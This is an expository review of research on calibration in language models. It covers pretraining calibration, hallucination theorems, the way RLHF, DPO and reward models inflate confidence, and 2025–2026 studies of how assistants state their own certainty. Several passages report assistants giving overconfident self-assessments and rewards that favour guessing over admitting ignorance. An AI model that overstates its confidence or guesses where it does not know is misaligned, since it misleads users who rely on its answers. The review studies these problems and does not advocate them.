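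The penalty used in pretraining, known as the log loss, is a proper scoring rule like the Brier score. If an event has probability $p$ and the model gives it probability $q$, the expected loss and its slope are

$$L(q) = -p\ln q - (1-p)\ln(1-q), \qquad L'(q) = \frac{q-p}{q(1-q)}.$$

The slope is negative when $q$ is below $p$ and positive when $q$ is above it, so the loss is lowest at $q = p$.

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, consider a model that is 70% confident on a group of questions but right on only 60% of them. If each answer counts only as right or wrong, the model's average loss is 0.696, and lowering its confidence to 60% would reduce this to 0.673. A rule that lowers the probability of the favoured answer whenever confidence is 70% could make this correction without any new knowledge about the questions. Nakkiran and colleagues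 prove that a model is perfectly calibrated if and only if no rule of this kind can reduce its loss. They then assume that pretraining finds any such correction that the model can easily learn, but they prove only weaker claims in support of this.

The argument depends on a low loss on new text, because a model can also reduce its training loss by memorising. Nakkiran and colleagues use this to explain why image classifiers like those of Guo and colleagues can be badly overconfident. Developers of classifiers care most about accuracy and often keep training while the loss on test data rises, whereas language-model developers monitor that loss and stop before it does.

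Calibration on tokens is weak evidence that whole statements are true. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, give the example of trigram models, which predict each word from the two before it. They are naturally calibrated on the next word but mostly produce gibberish. The training text can also be wrong, and if people usually complete a sentence with a popular misconception, a calibrated predictor gives that misconception a high probability. Kadavath and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments do not distinguish the truth from what people say.

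### Lettered options in 2022

Multiple-choice questions avoid part of this problem, because a single token can stand for a whole answer. Kadavath and colleagues gave such questions to their four pretrained models, the largest with 52 billion parameters. The questions came from BIG-bench (a large collaborative collection of tasks), MMLU (which covers 57 academic and professional subjects) and several smaller sets. The researchers measured confidence by the probabilities the models assigned to the option letters, as in the Jefferson example.

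Calibration improved with size in almost all cases, and the largest models were well calibrated. It also improved when the prompt included five worked examples. Calibration was worse in BIG-bench's usual format than with lettered options, because the usual format has the model write out its chosen option, and the option's wording can affect its probability.

The larger models were well calibrated even on LogiQA, a set of logic problems they found difficult, and on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. Kadavath and colleagues plotted calibration error against accuracy for every BIG-bench task and saw no noticeable correlation. Larger models were more accurate and better calibrated overall, but high accuracy on a particular task did not indicate that the model's confidence on that task was reliable.

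These results have a limit: accuracy and calibration both fell when "none of the above" was one of the answer options. On MMLU, this option replaced option (D), so it was correct whenever the original (D) had been. Even 20 worked examples did not solve the problem. To choose "none of the above", a model has to judge that every other option is wrong instead of just comparing them.

The test was not entirely fair, because the change can make a question ambiguous or impossible, although Kadavath and colleagues thought it made sense for the vast majority of MMLU questions. They also gave the models one option at a time and asked whether it was true or false, as in P(True). Half of these options were correct, and half were wrong ones chosen at random. The 52-billion-parameter model was well calibrated on this test, except for some overconfidence at the extremes. Its reasonably good judgment of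 single answers suggests that the unusual option itself caused part of the difficulty.

### Size and training time in 2023

Pythia, a family of eight open models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, allowed a cleaner test of the effect of size because its developers trained every model on the same text in the same order. In *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured the models' calibration on three tasks. The first was to predict a token in ordinary text from the same collection as the training data. Every model had an ECE below 0.1, with little difference between the smallest and the largest. The second was to predict the first token of a name or other entity in a Wikipedia passage, and on this task larger models were clearly more accurate and better calibrated.

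On the third task, MMLU, every model scored only slightly above chance, but ECE fell steadily as model size increased. The larger models' confidence was also lower and varied less. Zhu and colleagues suggest that these models may be more aware of their own limits. But random guesses at 25% confidence are perfectly calibrated, so the lower ECE does not show that the larger models' confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

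Zhu and colleagues also tracked the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model through training. On ordinary text, its calibration error fell very early and stayed low while accuracy continued to rise, so even an undertrained model can be well calibrated. Training had a stronger effect on the Wikipedia task, where accuracy was almost zero in the first thousand steps. On MMLU, calibration improved while accuracy barely rose, but the ECE increased at the final checkpoint, at 143,000 steps. This increase might be a sign of overfitting, but Pythia has no later checkpoints to test this.

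The LLaMA-2, FLAN-T5 and OPT model families also improved steadily with size, while the original LLaMA had exceptions. These studies are now mainly of historical interest because their models are several generations old, and because picking a letter or the first token of a name is much simpler than writing an answer.

### Calibration over meanings

To test free-form answers, Nakkiran and colleagues sampled 50 answers to each question at a temperature of 1, using a prompt with five examples, and grouped the answers by meaning. As in the agreement method, confidence was the share of samples with the same meaning, but they evaluated only the most common answer to each question. A model is calibrated over meanings if this share matches how often the most common answer is right.

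More than 650 experiments tested models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, including the Qwen, Mistral and Llama families. The experiments used two sets of mathematics problems and two sets of factual questions. Nearly all of the pretrained models, including models with fewer than a billion parameters, were well calibrated when they answered directly, whether in a word or a full sentence.

Calibration did not improve with scale. Nakkiran and colleagues found no correlation between a model's accuracy and its calibration error in these settings. They used accuracy as a proxy for scale because developers often don't publish training details. A small model that is often wrong can still be calibrated if its answers vary widely, while a larger model may be right more often and vary its answers correspondingly less.

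The earlier studies measured a different kind of calibration, so the results do not conflict. They may differ because linking answers to letters is a separate skill, and a small model may have trouble with it even if it gives sensible probabilities to answers written in words. This would fit the effect of format and worked examples in 2022, though neither group tested it directly.

Written reasoning was the main exception among pretrained models, as Nakkiran and colleagues had predicted from the log-loss argument. To make a particular answer less likely, a model has to adjust its probabilities from the first token onwards, so it needs to estimate how likely it is to give that answer. It doesn't need to estimate whether the answer is correct. Estimating how likely it is to give an answer is easy for a simple factual question but hard for a mathematics problem, where the model may be unable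 to predict its answer until it has worked through the steps.

The pretrained models were calibrated on mathematics when they answered immediately, and underconfident when they reasoned first. On school-level word problems, the most common answer after reasoning was almost always right, but many samples gave a different answer. If 30 of 50 samples give the same answer, for example, confidence is only 60% even if such answers are nearly always correct.

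Nakkiran and colleagues tested the explanation more directly by training small add-ons to five pretrained Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Each add-on had to predict the spread of its model's final answers from the question alone. They did this for one-word answers, full sentences and written reasoning. Where the add-on predicted the spread well, the original model also tended to be well calibrated. This supports the explanation, although the test used only one set of mathematics problems.

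The theory also assumes that the questions resemble the training text. TruthfulQA's questions do not, because they were chosen to attract common misconceptions, so Nakkiran and colleagues say that miscalibration on them would be consistent with their theory. The good results on TruthfulQA in 2022 came from a multiple-choice test, in which the model saw the correct answer among the options. When Tian and colleagues sampled free-form answers to the same questions, calibration was poor, but they were testing assistants, and assistant training can disturb calibration.

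### Why a calibrated model can still make things up

Kalai and Vempala prove that a pretrained model must make false statements at a certain minimum rate if it is calibrated in a particular sense. Their theorem concerns arbitrary facts, such as what a particular person had for lunch last Tuesday, which nobody can work out from other facts.

Suppose every training document states one such fact, and 20% of the documents state a fact found in no other document. If someone removes a document at random, there is a 20% chance that its fact is missing from the rest. A new document therefore has roughly a 20% chance of stating a fact that the training data lack (the Good-Turing estimate, from 1953). A calibrated model has to reproduce this feature, so at least about 20% of its statements will be ones it has not seen. It cannot tell which of these are true, and false statements about lunches vastly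 outnumber true ones, so nearly all of its new statements will be false.

The theorem makes this precise. With at least 99% probability over possible training sets,

$$\text{false-statement rate} \;\ge\; m - \text{miscalibration} - \frac{300\,F}{H} - \frac{7}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where $m$ is the number of facts that appear exactly once in the training data divided by $n$, the number of documents. $F$ is the number of true statements of this kind, and $H$ is the number of plausible false ones. With a million documents, $m$ = 0.2 and a million false statements for every true one, the last two terms come to 0.0003 and 0.007. A perfectly calibrated model would then make false statements at least 19.3% of the time. If miscalibration were 0.15, the minimum would fall to 4.3%.

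Kalai and Vempala use "calibration" in an unusual sense, comparing the probability that a model produces a statement with how often that statement occurs in natural text. The ECE instead compares confidence in an answer with the chance that it is right. Calibration in Kalai and Vempala's sense is impractical to measure for many models.

The proof assumes that the world doesn't change, the training data contain no errors, each document states at most one fact and the model writes without a prompt. Kalai and Vempala argue that errors in the data or unusual prompts would probably increase hallucination, but that some features of real text, such as several facts in one document, might lower the minimum rate. The most important assumption is that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. A weaker version of the theorem still holds if their probabilities differ somewhat, but the assumption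 fails for people with predictable eating habits, because a model could learn the pattern and guess correctly.

*Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) tested the relationship empirically. The effects of facts seen once and of miscalibration on false statements varied considerably with the type of model, its capacity and the data, so the paper claims only a qualitative link. The theorem is therefore more useful for explaining why some errors occur than for predicting how often a particular model will make them.

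The theorem also leaves many errors unexplained. A model can learn the rules of arithmetic, so the theorem does not explain why it would get a sum wrong. Nor does it explain errors about facts that appear many times in the training data. Kalai and Vempala point out that the titles of books and articles tend to appear repeatedly, so invented references may have another cause, such as limited capacity.

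Making a model less calibrated would not necessarily make it more truthful. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, use the same framework but replace calibration with a simpler property, the probability that a model produces statements absent from its training data. They show that any model with this property will, with high probability, sometimes make false statements, whether or not it is calibrated. More training data alone would not prevent this. However, the result depends a good deal on the framework's assumption that unseen statements are almost always false and indistinguishable from one another. In practice, a model can produce a correct sum that nobody has written down before.

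A model can avoid false statements by declining to answer. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extend the theorem to models that receive prompts and can reply "I don't know". They treat generation as a harder version of telling valid statements from errors. In the simplest case, without prompts, they mix equal shares of valid statements and random errors, and classify a statement as valid if the model gives it a high enough probability. They then show that

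$$\text{error rate} \;\ge\; 2 \times \text{misclassification rate} - \frac{V}{E} - \delta$$

where $V$ and $E$ are the numbers of valid statements and possible errors. The last term, $\delta$, takes all the statements classified as valid and compares their total probability under the model with their share of the training text. For a model that always writes "I don't know", $\delta$ is large enough to cancel the first term, so the inequality does not require any errors. Such a model is a very poor predictor of text, which is why pretraining would not produce it.

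An assistant does not have to imitate its training text and can choose which questions to answer. Suppose someone asks for 100 people's birthdays and the assistant knows 80 of them. If it guesses the other 20 at random and reports a confidence of 1 in 365 for each, it is well calibrated but will probably get all 20 wrong. If it declines those 20 questions, it makes no false statements, and its confidence in its other 80 answers can still be perfectly calibrated.

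## What does training as an assistant do to calibration?

Assistant training often makes a model overconfident, though how much depends on the stage of training and on how researchers measure the model's confidence. Reinforcement learning can concentrate probability on answers that were already likely. It can also reward confident wording whether or not the confidence is justified.

### How a reward sharpens probabilities

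RLHF starts with people comparing pairs of replies. Developers train a reward model, also called a preference model, to give the preferred reply a higher score, and then use reinforcement learning to make the assistant's replies score well. They usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. For a single question, let $p_0(y)$ be the starting model's probability of answer $y$, $p(y)$ the new probability and $r(y)$ the reward. Training then tries to maximise

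$$\sum_y p(y)\,r(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y p(y)\ln\frac{p(y)}{p_0(y)}.$$

The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are the same and grows as they separate. The number $\beta$ sets the price of separating them. At the maximum, $r(y) - \beta \ln\frac{p(y)}{p_0(y)}$ has the same value for every answer, because otherwise shifting a little probability from one answer to another would raise the total. Rearranging gives

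$$p(y) \propto p_0(y)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(y)}{\beta}\right).$$

If the starting model is calibrated and people tend to prefer correct answers, its likelier answers should earn more reward. Suppose the reward rises with the logarithm of the starting probability, so that $r(y) = a\ln p_0(y) + c$ with $a$ above zero. Then

$$p(y) \propto p_0(y)^{\,1 + a/\beta}.$$

Raising probabilities to a power $k$ and rescaling them to sum to 1 has the same effect as setting the temperature to $1/k$, so a power above 1 sharpens them. If three answers have probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, a power of 2.5 changes these to about 0.84, 0.15 and 0.01. The most likely answer is still right 60% of the time, but the model now gives it a probability of 84%. Training can therefore worsen calibration while improving accuracy. The model gives its best guess more often, so a sampled answer is right 55% of the time,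 up from 46%.

This is an idealisation, because a real reward also depends on tone, length and much else. If the third answer earned $2\beta$ more than the other two, the probabilities would become about 0.37, 0.18 and 0.45, and no change of temperature could restore the original order. Real training may also stop well before the optimum. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, set $\beta$ to only 0.001 and thought the penalty might be unnecessary. At the optimum, such a small $\beta$ would put almost all the probability on the highest-scoring reply, so the length of training probably limited the change more than the penalty did.

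### Before and after assistant training

The best-known evidence comes from OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI took a subset of MMLU and plotted the probability GPT-4 gave to each option letter against how often that option was correct. The pretrained model was very well calibrated, with an expected calibration error of 0.007, but the error rose to 0.074 after post-training. The plots only compare the model before and after post-training, so they do not show which stage worsened calibration. On TruthfulQA's questions about misconceptions, the pretrained model was only slightly more accurate than GPT-3.5, while the RLHF version was far more accurate.

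Kadavath and colleagues had seen a similar loss of calibration a year earlier, in what they called a quick experiment. They trained their own pretrained models with the recipe of Bai and colleagues, which has no separate instruction-tuning stage, so the comparison comes closer to isolating the effect of reinforcement learning. The models looked very miscalibrated, but a temperature of 2.5 largely fixed the problem on three evaluations. This is consistent with the sharpening argument, since a temperature of 2.5 exactly reverses a power of 2.5 and turns 0.84, 0.15 and 0.01 back into 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. Kadavath and colleagues warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that temperature could not fix.

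For Llama-2-70B, Tian and colleagues found that RLHF generally worsened the calibration of the model's log-probabilities. They also tried temperature corrections on the chat version, using confidence estimated from ten sampled answers. Even with a temperature fitted to each question set, the expected calibration error fell by only 18% on trivia, 29% on science and 11% on misconceptions. The correction removed at most a third of the error for each of the five assistants they tested. This may be partly because the estimated confidence is 100% when all ten samples agree, and no temperature can lower it.

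Zhu and colleagues, by contrast, found that RLHF caused no significant loss of calibration beyond that from instruction tuning, even after three passes through the data. They first tuned LLaMA-7B on instructions from either Alpaca, a synthetic collection that GPT-3 expanded from 175 seed tasks, or OpenAssistant, which volunteers wrote. This generally worsened calibration, and Alpaca worsened it most. They then applied RLHF to the Alpaca model.

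Nakkiran and colleagues found nearly the reverse in three models descended from Mistral-7B. The pretrained and instruction-tuned models were better calibrated, and only the version further trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs of replies without a separate reward model, was significantly miscalibrated.

| Source | Stages compared | Confidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
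| *GPT-4 Technical Report* | Pretraining, then all post-training | Option letters | Much worse |
| Kadavath and colleagues | Pretraining, then RLHF | Token probabilities | Much worse, largely repaired by temperature |
| Tian and colleagues | Llama-2-70B before and after RLHF | Log-probabilities | Generally worse |
| Zhu and colleagues | Pretraining, instruction tuning, then RLHF | Next token or option letter | Worse after instruction tuning, then little change |
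| Nakkiran and colleagues | Pretraining, instruction tuning, then DPO | Agreement in meaning | Significantly worse after DPO |

Zhu and colleagues' result does not show that RLHF is harmless to calibration. They started RLHF from a model whose calibration had already suffered, whereas the GPT-4 and Kadavath comparisons started from pretrained models. They also used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small number of added ones. In their own instruction-tuning tests, more training worsened calibration by only around 0.001 with LoRA, but visibly with full training. The feedback also came from GPT-4's rankings of the replies rather than from humans.

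The disagreement about instruction tuning is probably related to overfitting. Instruction tuning uses the same log loss as pretraining, but Zhu and colleagues trained for three passes over a small dataset, and calibration usually worsened with each pass. On MMLU, the model tuned on OpenAssistant was better calibrated than the original LLaMA after one pass, but its calibration then worsened. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the variety of the human-written data limited the harm, though they did not test this directly.

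DPO lacks the protection of a proper scoring rule. It rearranges the formula for the optimum to express the reward as $r(y) = \beta\ln\frac{p(y)}{p_0(y)}$ plus a constant. Training then raises this reward for the chosen reply relative to the rejected one. If one reply wins every comparison in the data, raising its relative probability always lowers the loss. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) reports significant overconfidence in a DPO-trained Llama-3.1-8B and finds that further fine-tuning reduced it.

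The GPT-4, LLaMA-7B and Llama-2 results are now mostly of historical interest. They show what particular kinds of training can do to a model, but are little help in predicting how a current assistant would score.

### Reward models that favour confident wording

Sharpening acts on the probabilities behind an answer, but verbalised confidence is text, so a reward model can also score it directly. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) examined two pairs of open models before and after preference training. One pair used DPO and the other used PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a common reinforcement learning algorithm. Each model answered multiple-choice questions from CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, and rated its confidence from 0 to 10. The ratings were fairly spread out before preference training and mostly near the top of the scale afterwards.

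To look for the cause, the researchers used RewardBench, a collection of prompts that each come with a better and a worse reply. They added random confidence ratings to the replies, from 7 to 10 for high confidence and from 0 to 3 for low, so the ratings held no information about quality. When two copies of the same reply differed only in the rating, the reward models consistently gave a higher score to the copy with the higher rating, even if the reply was the worse of the original pair. When the better reply carried a low rating and the worse reply a high one, the reward models chose the worse reply much more often than they had without ratings.

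Leng and colleagues tried two corrections. The first, PPO-M, fine-tunes the reward model on copies of each chosen reply $y_c$ and rejected reply $y_r$ with high ($h$) and low ($l$) ratings. It uses the loss

$$-\ln\sigma\big(R(y_c,h)-R(y_c,l)\big) - \ln\sigma\big(R(y_r,l)-R(y_r,h)\big),$$

where $R$ is the reward model's score and $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$. Minimising it teaches the reward model to favour high confidence on chosen replies and low confidence on rejected ones.

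The second correction, PPO-C, leaves the reward model alone. It removes the written rating, scores the remaining reply as $\hat r$ and compares this with a running average $\bar r$ of recent scores. With the rating rescaled to a number $s$ between 0 and 1, the final reward is

$$r = \hat r + 2(\hat r - \bar r)(s - 0.5).$$

A reply that scores one point above average gains a point if it states full confidence and loses a point if it states zero confidence. The adjustment is reversed for a reply one point below average. Neither correction requires knowing which answers are true. However, the PPO-C adjustment is linear in $s$, so the best confidence rating for any reply is either 0 or 1. It is therefore not a proper scoring rule, unlike some later rewards designed for honest confidence.

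The table gives the ECE of verbalised confidence for Llama3-8B when it answered without written reasoning.

| Question set | Before PPO | Plain PPO | PPO-M | PPO-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ (science) | 0.093 | 0.068 | 0.027 | 0.032 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.208 | 0.173 | 0.121 | 0.046 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.461 | 0.425 | 0.399 | 0.349 |
| Professional knowledge | 0.431 | 0.408 | 0.385 | 0.332 |
| Object counting | 0.505 | 0.508 | 0.479 | 0.441 |
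| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.861 | 0.884 | 0.839 | 0.803 |

In the table, plain PPO lowered Llama's ECE on four of the six question sets, and on five when the model wrote out its reasoning, although Leng and colleagues summarise plain PPO as harmful to calibration. Mistral-7B's ECE rose slightly on five of the six sets without written reasoning. Changes in accuracy complicate the comparison. When Llama reasoned through the school mathematics problems, plain PPO reduced its ECE from 0.437 to 0.257 while accuracy rose from 55% to 74%. If every group of answers was overconfident, mean confidence was about 99% before and after. Llama's calibration improved because it got more answers right, with no sign that it had become more cautious.

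Another comparison gives stronger evidence of the bias. Plain PPO training did not include requests for confidence ratings, so the reward model's preference for high ratings could have little effect. Leng and colleagues therefore also trained a version with such requests in a quarter of the single-turn prompts, using the uncorrected reward model. Without written reasoning, Llama's ECE was then higher than the starting model's on five of the six sets, reaching 0.548 on TruthfulQA. Its AUROC was close to 0.5 on all six, as it would be if the model gave almost every answer the same rating.

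The corrections helped much more with the level of confidence than with discrimination. On the science questions, PPO-C more than halved the ECE compared with plain PPO, from 0.068 to 0.032, but the AUROC dropped from 0.65 to 0.59. On the other five sets, the AUROC ranged from 0.49 to 0.58. The corrections had little effect on general quality. On MT-Bench, a test of conversational ability, Llama scored 8.00 with plain PPO, 8.05 with PPO-M and 7.87 with PPO-C.

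The chat format may inflate confidence too. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites evidence that instruction-tuned models are significantly more confident in an answer presented as their own output than in the same answer from a user.

### How well calibrated is the reward model?

A reward model predicts which reply people will prefer, and researchers can check those predictions for calibration. If the scores of two replies differ by $\Delta$, the predicted probability that a person prefers the higher-scoring one is

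$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\Delta}}.$$

When a reward model gives two responses equal scores, it predicts that people will prefer each one half the time. A difference of 1 predicts that they will prefer the higher-scoring response 73% of the time, and a difference of 2 predicts 88%. Bai and colleagues tested these predictions on comparisons they had held back from training. Reward models trained only on judgments of helpfulness were very well calibrated, and those trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness were slightly underconfident.

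A well-calibrated reward model does not make the assistant well calibrated. Suppose 80% of people prefer answer A to answer B. The calibrated score difference is then $\ln 4$, and the formula for the optimum multiplies the odds of A against B by $4^{1/\beta}$. This factor is 4 if $\beta$ is 1 and about a million if $\beta$ is 0.1. Training on an accurate estimate of a moderate preference can therefore make the assistant give A almost every time. The reward model also estimates which answer people prefer, and people sometimes prefer a false one.

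The reward models' calibration also worsened at high scores, which reinforcement learning pushes the assistant towards. Bai and colleagues found that their reward models were less accurate at choosing between two replies that both scored highly. Such replies are harder to tell apart, rarer in the training data and closer together in score. To study the effect on training, they trained a separate reward model on each half of the comparisons, then used one to train the assistant and the other as a check. The two gave similar scores until about 150,000 training samples, after which the first rated the assistant more highly than the second did. The first model had become overconfident about the replies it was rewarding, an example of a reward model failing on data unlike its training data. The check could miss errors that both models shared. Larger reward models were more robust. The researchers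 also proposed retraining on new comparisons from the latest assistant, which they did about once a week.

On a separate test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, the reward model was confidently wrong about three pairs of replies, each made up of an admission of ignorance and a fluent but misleading answer. The worst error was on a question about how US presidential elections work. The reward model gave a much higher score to a detailed reply that put the total number of electors at 270 (there are 538) than to one that apologised for not knowing. People had written these replies, so they were probably unlike the model-written replies in the training data. But Bai and colleagues also report that their crowdworkers, whom they did not expect to check many facts, often preferred replies with links that did not work. A reward model trained on such judgments could easily learn to give higher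 scores to answers that merely look well informed.

### Rewards for checkable answers

None of the before-and-after comparisons above isolates reinforcement learning on checkable tasks such as mathematics. The reward for these tasks is usually 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. This removes the bias towards confident wording if the grading program checks only the answer, but it does not remove the incentive to sharpen.

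On a question the model has practised, training raises the probability of the right answer, so confidence and accuracy improve together. New questions are different, because the model can't know which answer will earn the reward. If it starts out calibrated, the expected reward for an answer equals its starting probability, and the formula for the optimum becomes

$$p(y) \propto p_0(y)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{p_0(y)}{\beta}\right).$$

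With $\beta$ at 0.2, probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10 become about 0.89, 0.10 and 0.01. Without any penalty, the best policy is to give the most probable answer every time. That would raise accuracy from 46% to 60%, but repeated samples would all give the same answer, so confidence measured from them would be 100%. This argument is also idealised, and it concerns confidence read from token probabilities or samples. Rewarding only correct answers does not directly push verbalised confidence up or down.

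Sharpening could also improve calibration where the starting model is underconfident. Nakkiran and colleagues found that pretrained models were underconfident when they reasoned before answering mathematics problems. If a model's most common answer is right 95% of the time but appears in only 60% of its samples, raising that share to 90% would shrink the gap between confidence and accuracy from 35 points to 5. The same sharpening would damage calibration on direct factual questions, where the pretrained models were already well calibrated. A single average over both kinds of question could hide both effects.

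A correctness reward also discourages abstention, because a guess has some chance of earning the reward and "I don't know" has none. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* takes this argument from Kalai and colleagues and applies it to training as well as to benchmarks. It predicts that standard training will keep degrading calibration until developers measure it. That is too strong as a general rule, since plain PPO lowered Llama's calibration error on most question sets, but the incentive to guess exists whenever a wrong answer is penalized no more than "I don't know".

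## How well calibrated are the assistants of 2025 and 2026?

Assistants released in 2025 and 2026 tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. The largest errors appear when a model predicts whether it will complete a long task. Nearly all the evidence concerns verbalised confidence, because developers of commercial models often restrict access to token probabilities.

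### Eleven assistants and six tests

In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested 11 assistants from 2024 and 2025. They preregistered the study, committing to a set of analyses in advance. They classed five of the assistants as reasoning models (DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-o3, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4) and six as chat models (Claude Haiku 3, DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o and two sizes of Llama 3.1). On five of the six tests, they prompted the assistants for some reasoning, an answer and a probability that the answer was right.

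Mean confidence was 88% and accuracy was 79%, so the models were overconfident by nine points. Averaging the study's detailed results over all the questions gives about 81% and 72% instead. The levels are therefore uncertain, but the gap is nine points either way. It varies a great deal from test to test, as these averages over the 11 models show:

| Test | Questions | Confidence | Accuracy | Overconfidence (points) |
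|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT reading passages | 173 | 82.0% | 94.4% | −12 |
| Science trivia (SciQ) | 995 | 91.0% | 96.2% | −5 |
| Life expectancy (LifeEval) | 751 | 60.6% | 53.4% | +7 |
| True-or-false trivia (BoolQ) | 2,503 | 92.4% | 82.0% | +10 |
| Judging supplied answers (HaluEval) | 1,790 | 68.9% | 52.1% | +17 |
| LSAT logic problems | 86 | 84.0% | 58.6% | +25 |

The models were underconfident on the two tests they found easiest and most overconfident on the logic problems. They were also overconfident on BoolQ and HaluEval, which supply two-thirds of the questions, so the overall figure depends on the mix of tests.

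GPT-o3 answered 97% of the logic problems correctly and stated an average confidence of 82%, while Llama-3.1-8B answered 34% correctly and stated 89%. A user who chose between the two models by their stated confidence would have trusted the less accurate one. GPT-o3 was underconfident on all four of the ordinary question-and-answer tests, with average confidence between 76% and 83% and accuracy between 86% and 98%.

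For HaluEval, by contrast, the researchers supplied the answers, about half of them deliberately false, and asked the models only for their confidence in each. The "accuracy" of 52% is the share of answers that were true, so a perfect judge would average 52% confidence. GPT-o3 averaged 54%, but Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 96%, which means it gave high confidence to nearly every answer, true or false. The prompt told each model that it had given the answer itself earlier, which may have raised the ratings, since instruction-tuned models tend to be more confident in answers presented as their own.

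The researchers' data cleaning may have affected the results on the logic problems. They kept only questions that every model had answered in a usable format, which reduced this test from 230 questions to 86. They also dropped 54 responses such as "maybe" and "I'm not sure", although such responses can be a useful signal of uncertainty.

Michael and colleagues also compared stated confidence with token probabilities for GPT-4o and the two Llama models. Stated confidence had the lower ECE in most cases, and token probabilities tended to be the higher of the two. This is weak evidence against token probabilities, because the models wrote out their reasoning before answering. Once a model has written "therefore the answer should be C", it will almost certainly give the token "C" as its answer, whether or not C is right.

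### A test with known probabilities

On most tests, researchers learn how hard a question was only from how often models get it right. Michael and colleagues designed LifeEval so that they could calculate the difficulty in advance. Each question gives a person's sex and an age that the person has already reached. The model guesses the age at death and states its confidence that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. If the guess is $k$, the margin is $r$ and the person has reached age $a$, the probability that the guess succeeds is

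$$P(k-r \le y \le k+r \mid y \ge a) = \sum_{i=k-r}^{k+r} S_i\,q_i,$$

where $y$ is the age at death, $S_i$ is the chance that a person who has reached age $a$ lives to age $i$, and $q_i$ is the chance that someone who reaches age $i$ dies at that age. Both come from the life tables of the US Social Security Administration. If 60% of a group live to 85, for example, and 10% of those who reach 85 die at that age, then 6% of the group die at 85. Adding up the figures for ages 80 to 90 gives the probability that a guess of 85 is right to within five years.

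The best possible guesses would succeed 56.8% of the time on average. Ten of the 11 models came within four points of that, and the other, Llama-3.1-8B, reached 48.4%. Because the models guessed about equally well, differences in their ECE mostly reflect differences in stated confidence.

| Average on LifeEval | Reasoning models | Chat models |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that the guess succeeds | 54.2% | 52.8% |
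| Stated confidence | 53.5% | 66.5% |
| ECE | 0.037 | 0.150 |
| Correlation of confidence with true probability | 0.94 | 0.48 |
| Rise in overconfidence with difficulty | 0.168 | 0.732 |
| Confidences that are multiples of 5% | 61.1% | 91.4% |

The fifth row is the slope of a line fitted to overconfidence against difficulty. The slope is 0 if confidence falls exactly as fast as the chance of success, and 1 if confidence does not change with difficulty. Claude Haiku 3 had a slope of 0.996. Its stated confidence averaged about 80% and hardly fell when the margin narrowed from 20 years to 1.

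Across all 11 models, average confidence on the hardest questions, those with a one-year margin, was 34.2%, while the true probability was 9.6%. With a 20-year margin, confidence was 80.5% and the true probability was 92.0%.

The reasoning models' advantage comes partly from memory, since the life tables are public and some models had probably seen them in training. Michael and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4 to check every response for signs of specific values from the tables. The check found strong evidence in about 71% of the responses from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and in 50% of those from GPT-o3, but in almost none from GPT-4o or the two Claude Sonnet models. Among responses with no sign of the tables, the average ECE was 0.044 for the reasoning models and 0.133 for the chat models. However, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-o3 had only 35 to 45 such responses each. Claude Sonnet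 3.7 is a better test because it had 692. Its ECE on those was 0.037, compared with 0.084 for GPT-4o.

It is less clear that training to reason caused the difference. The chat group includes older and smaller models, and every model was prompted to reason before answering. The groups also nearly overlap, with an ECE of 0.063 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 0.085 for GPT-4o on the full test.

### Why hard questions produce overconfidence

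Psychologists have known since the 1970s that people are overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, a pattern called the hard-easy effect. Michael and colleagues favour the simplest explanation for it, regression to the mean. Confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy, so it varies less with difficulty than accuracy does. Suppose that confidence $c$ follows accuracy $a$ only in part, by a fraction $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, and that the two agree when accuracy is $m$. Then

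$$c = m + \lambda(a-m), \qquad c - a = (1-\lambda)(m-a).$$

A model is overconfident when its accuracy is below $m$ and underconfident when its accuracy is above $m$. On LifeEval, average confidence rose by 46.3 points between the hardest and easiest margins while the true probability rose by 82.4 points, so $\lambda$ is about 0.56. A straight line through the results at those two margins puts $m$ at about 66%. If these models averaged 66% accuracy on a test, they would look well calibrated on average, but their confidence would still be wrong at most levels of difficulty.

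A forecaster can show this effect without making a mistake. Suppose a test mixes equal numbers of two kinds of question, and a model gets 90% of one kind right and 50% of the other. If the model lacks the resolution to tell them apart, the best it can do is state 70% for every question, which is perfectly calibrated over the whole test. A researcher who later sorts the questions by difficulty will find the model 20 points overconfident on the hard ones and 20 points underconfident on the easy ones.

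This could account for some of the pattern on the ordinary tests, where the researchers made the comparison by difficulty after seeing the results. It cannot account for the pattern on LifeEval, because the question states the margin, which is enough information to work out that a guess will probably not fall within one year.

### Confidence Bench and its ranking

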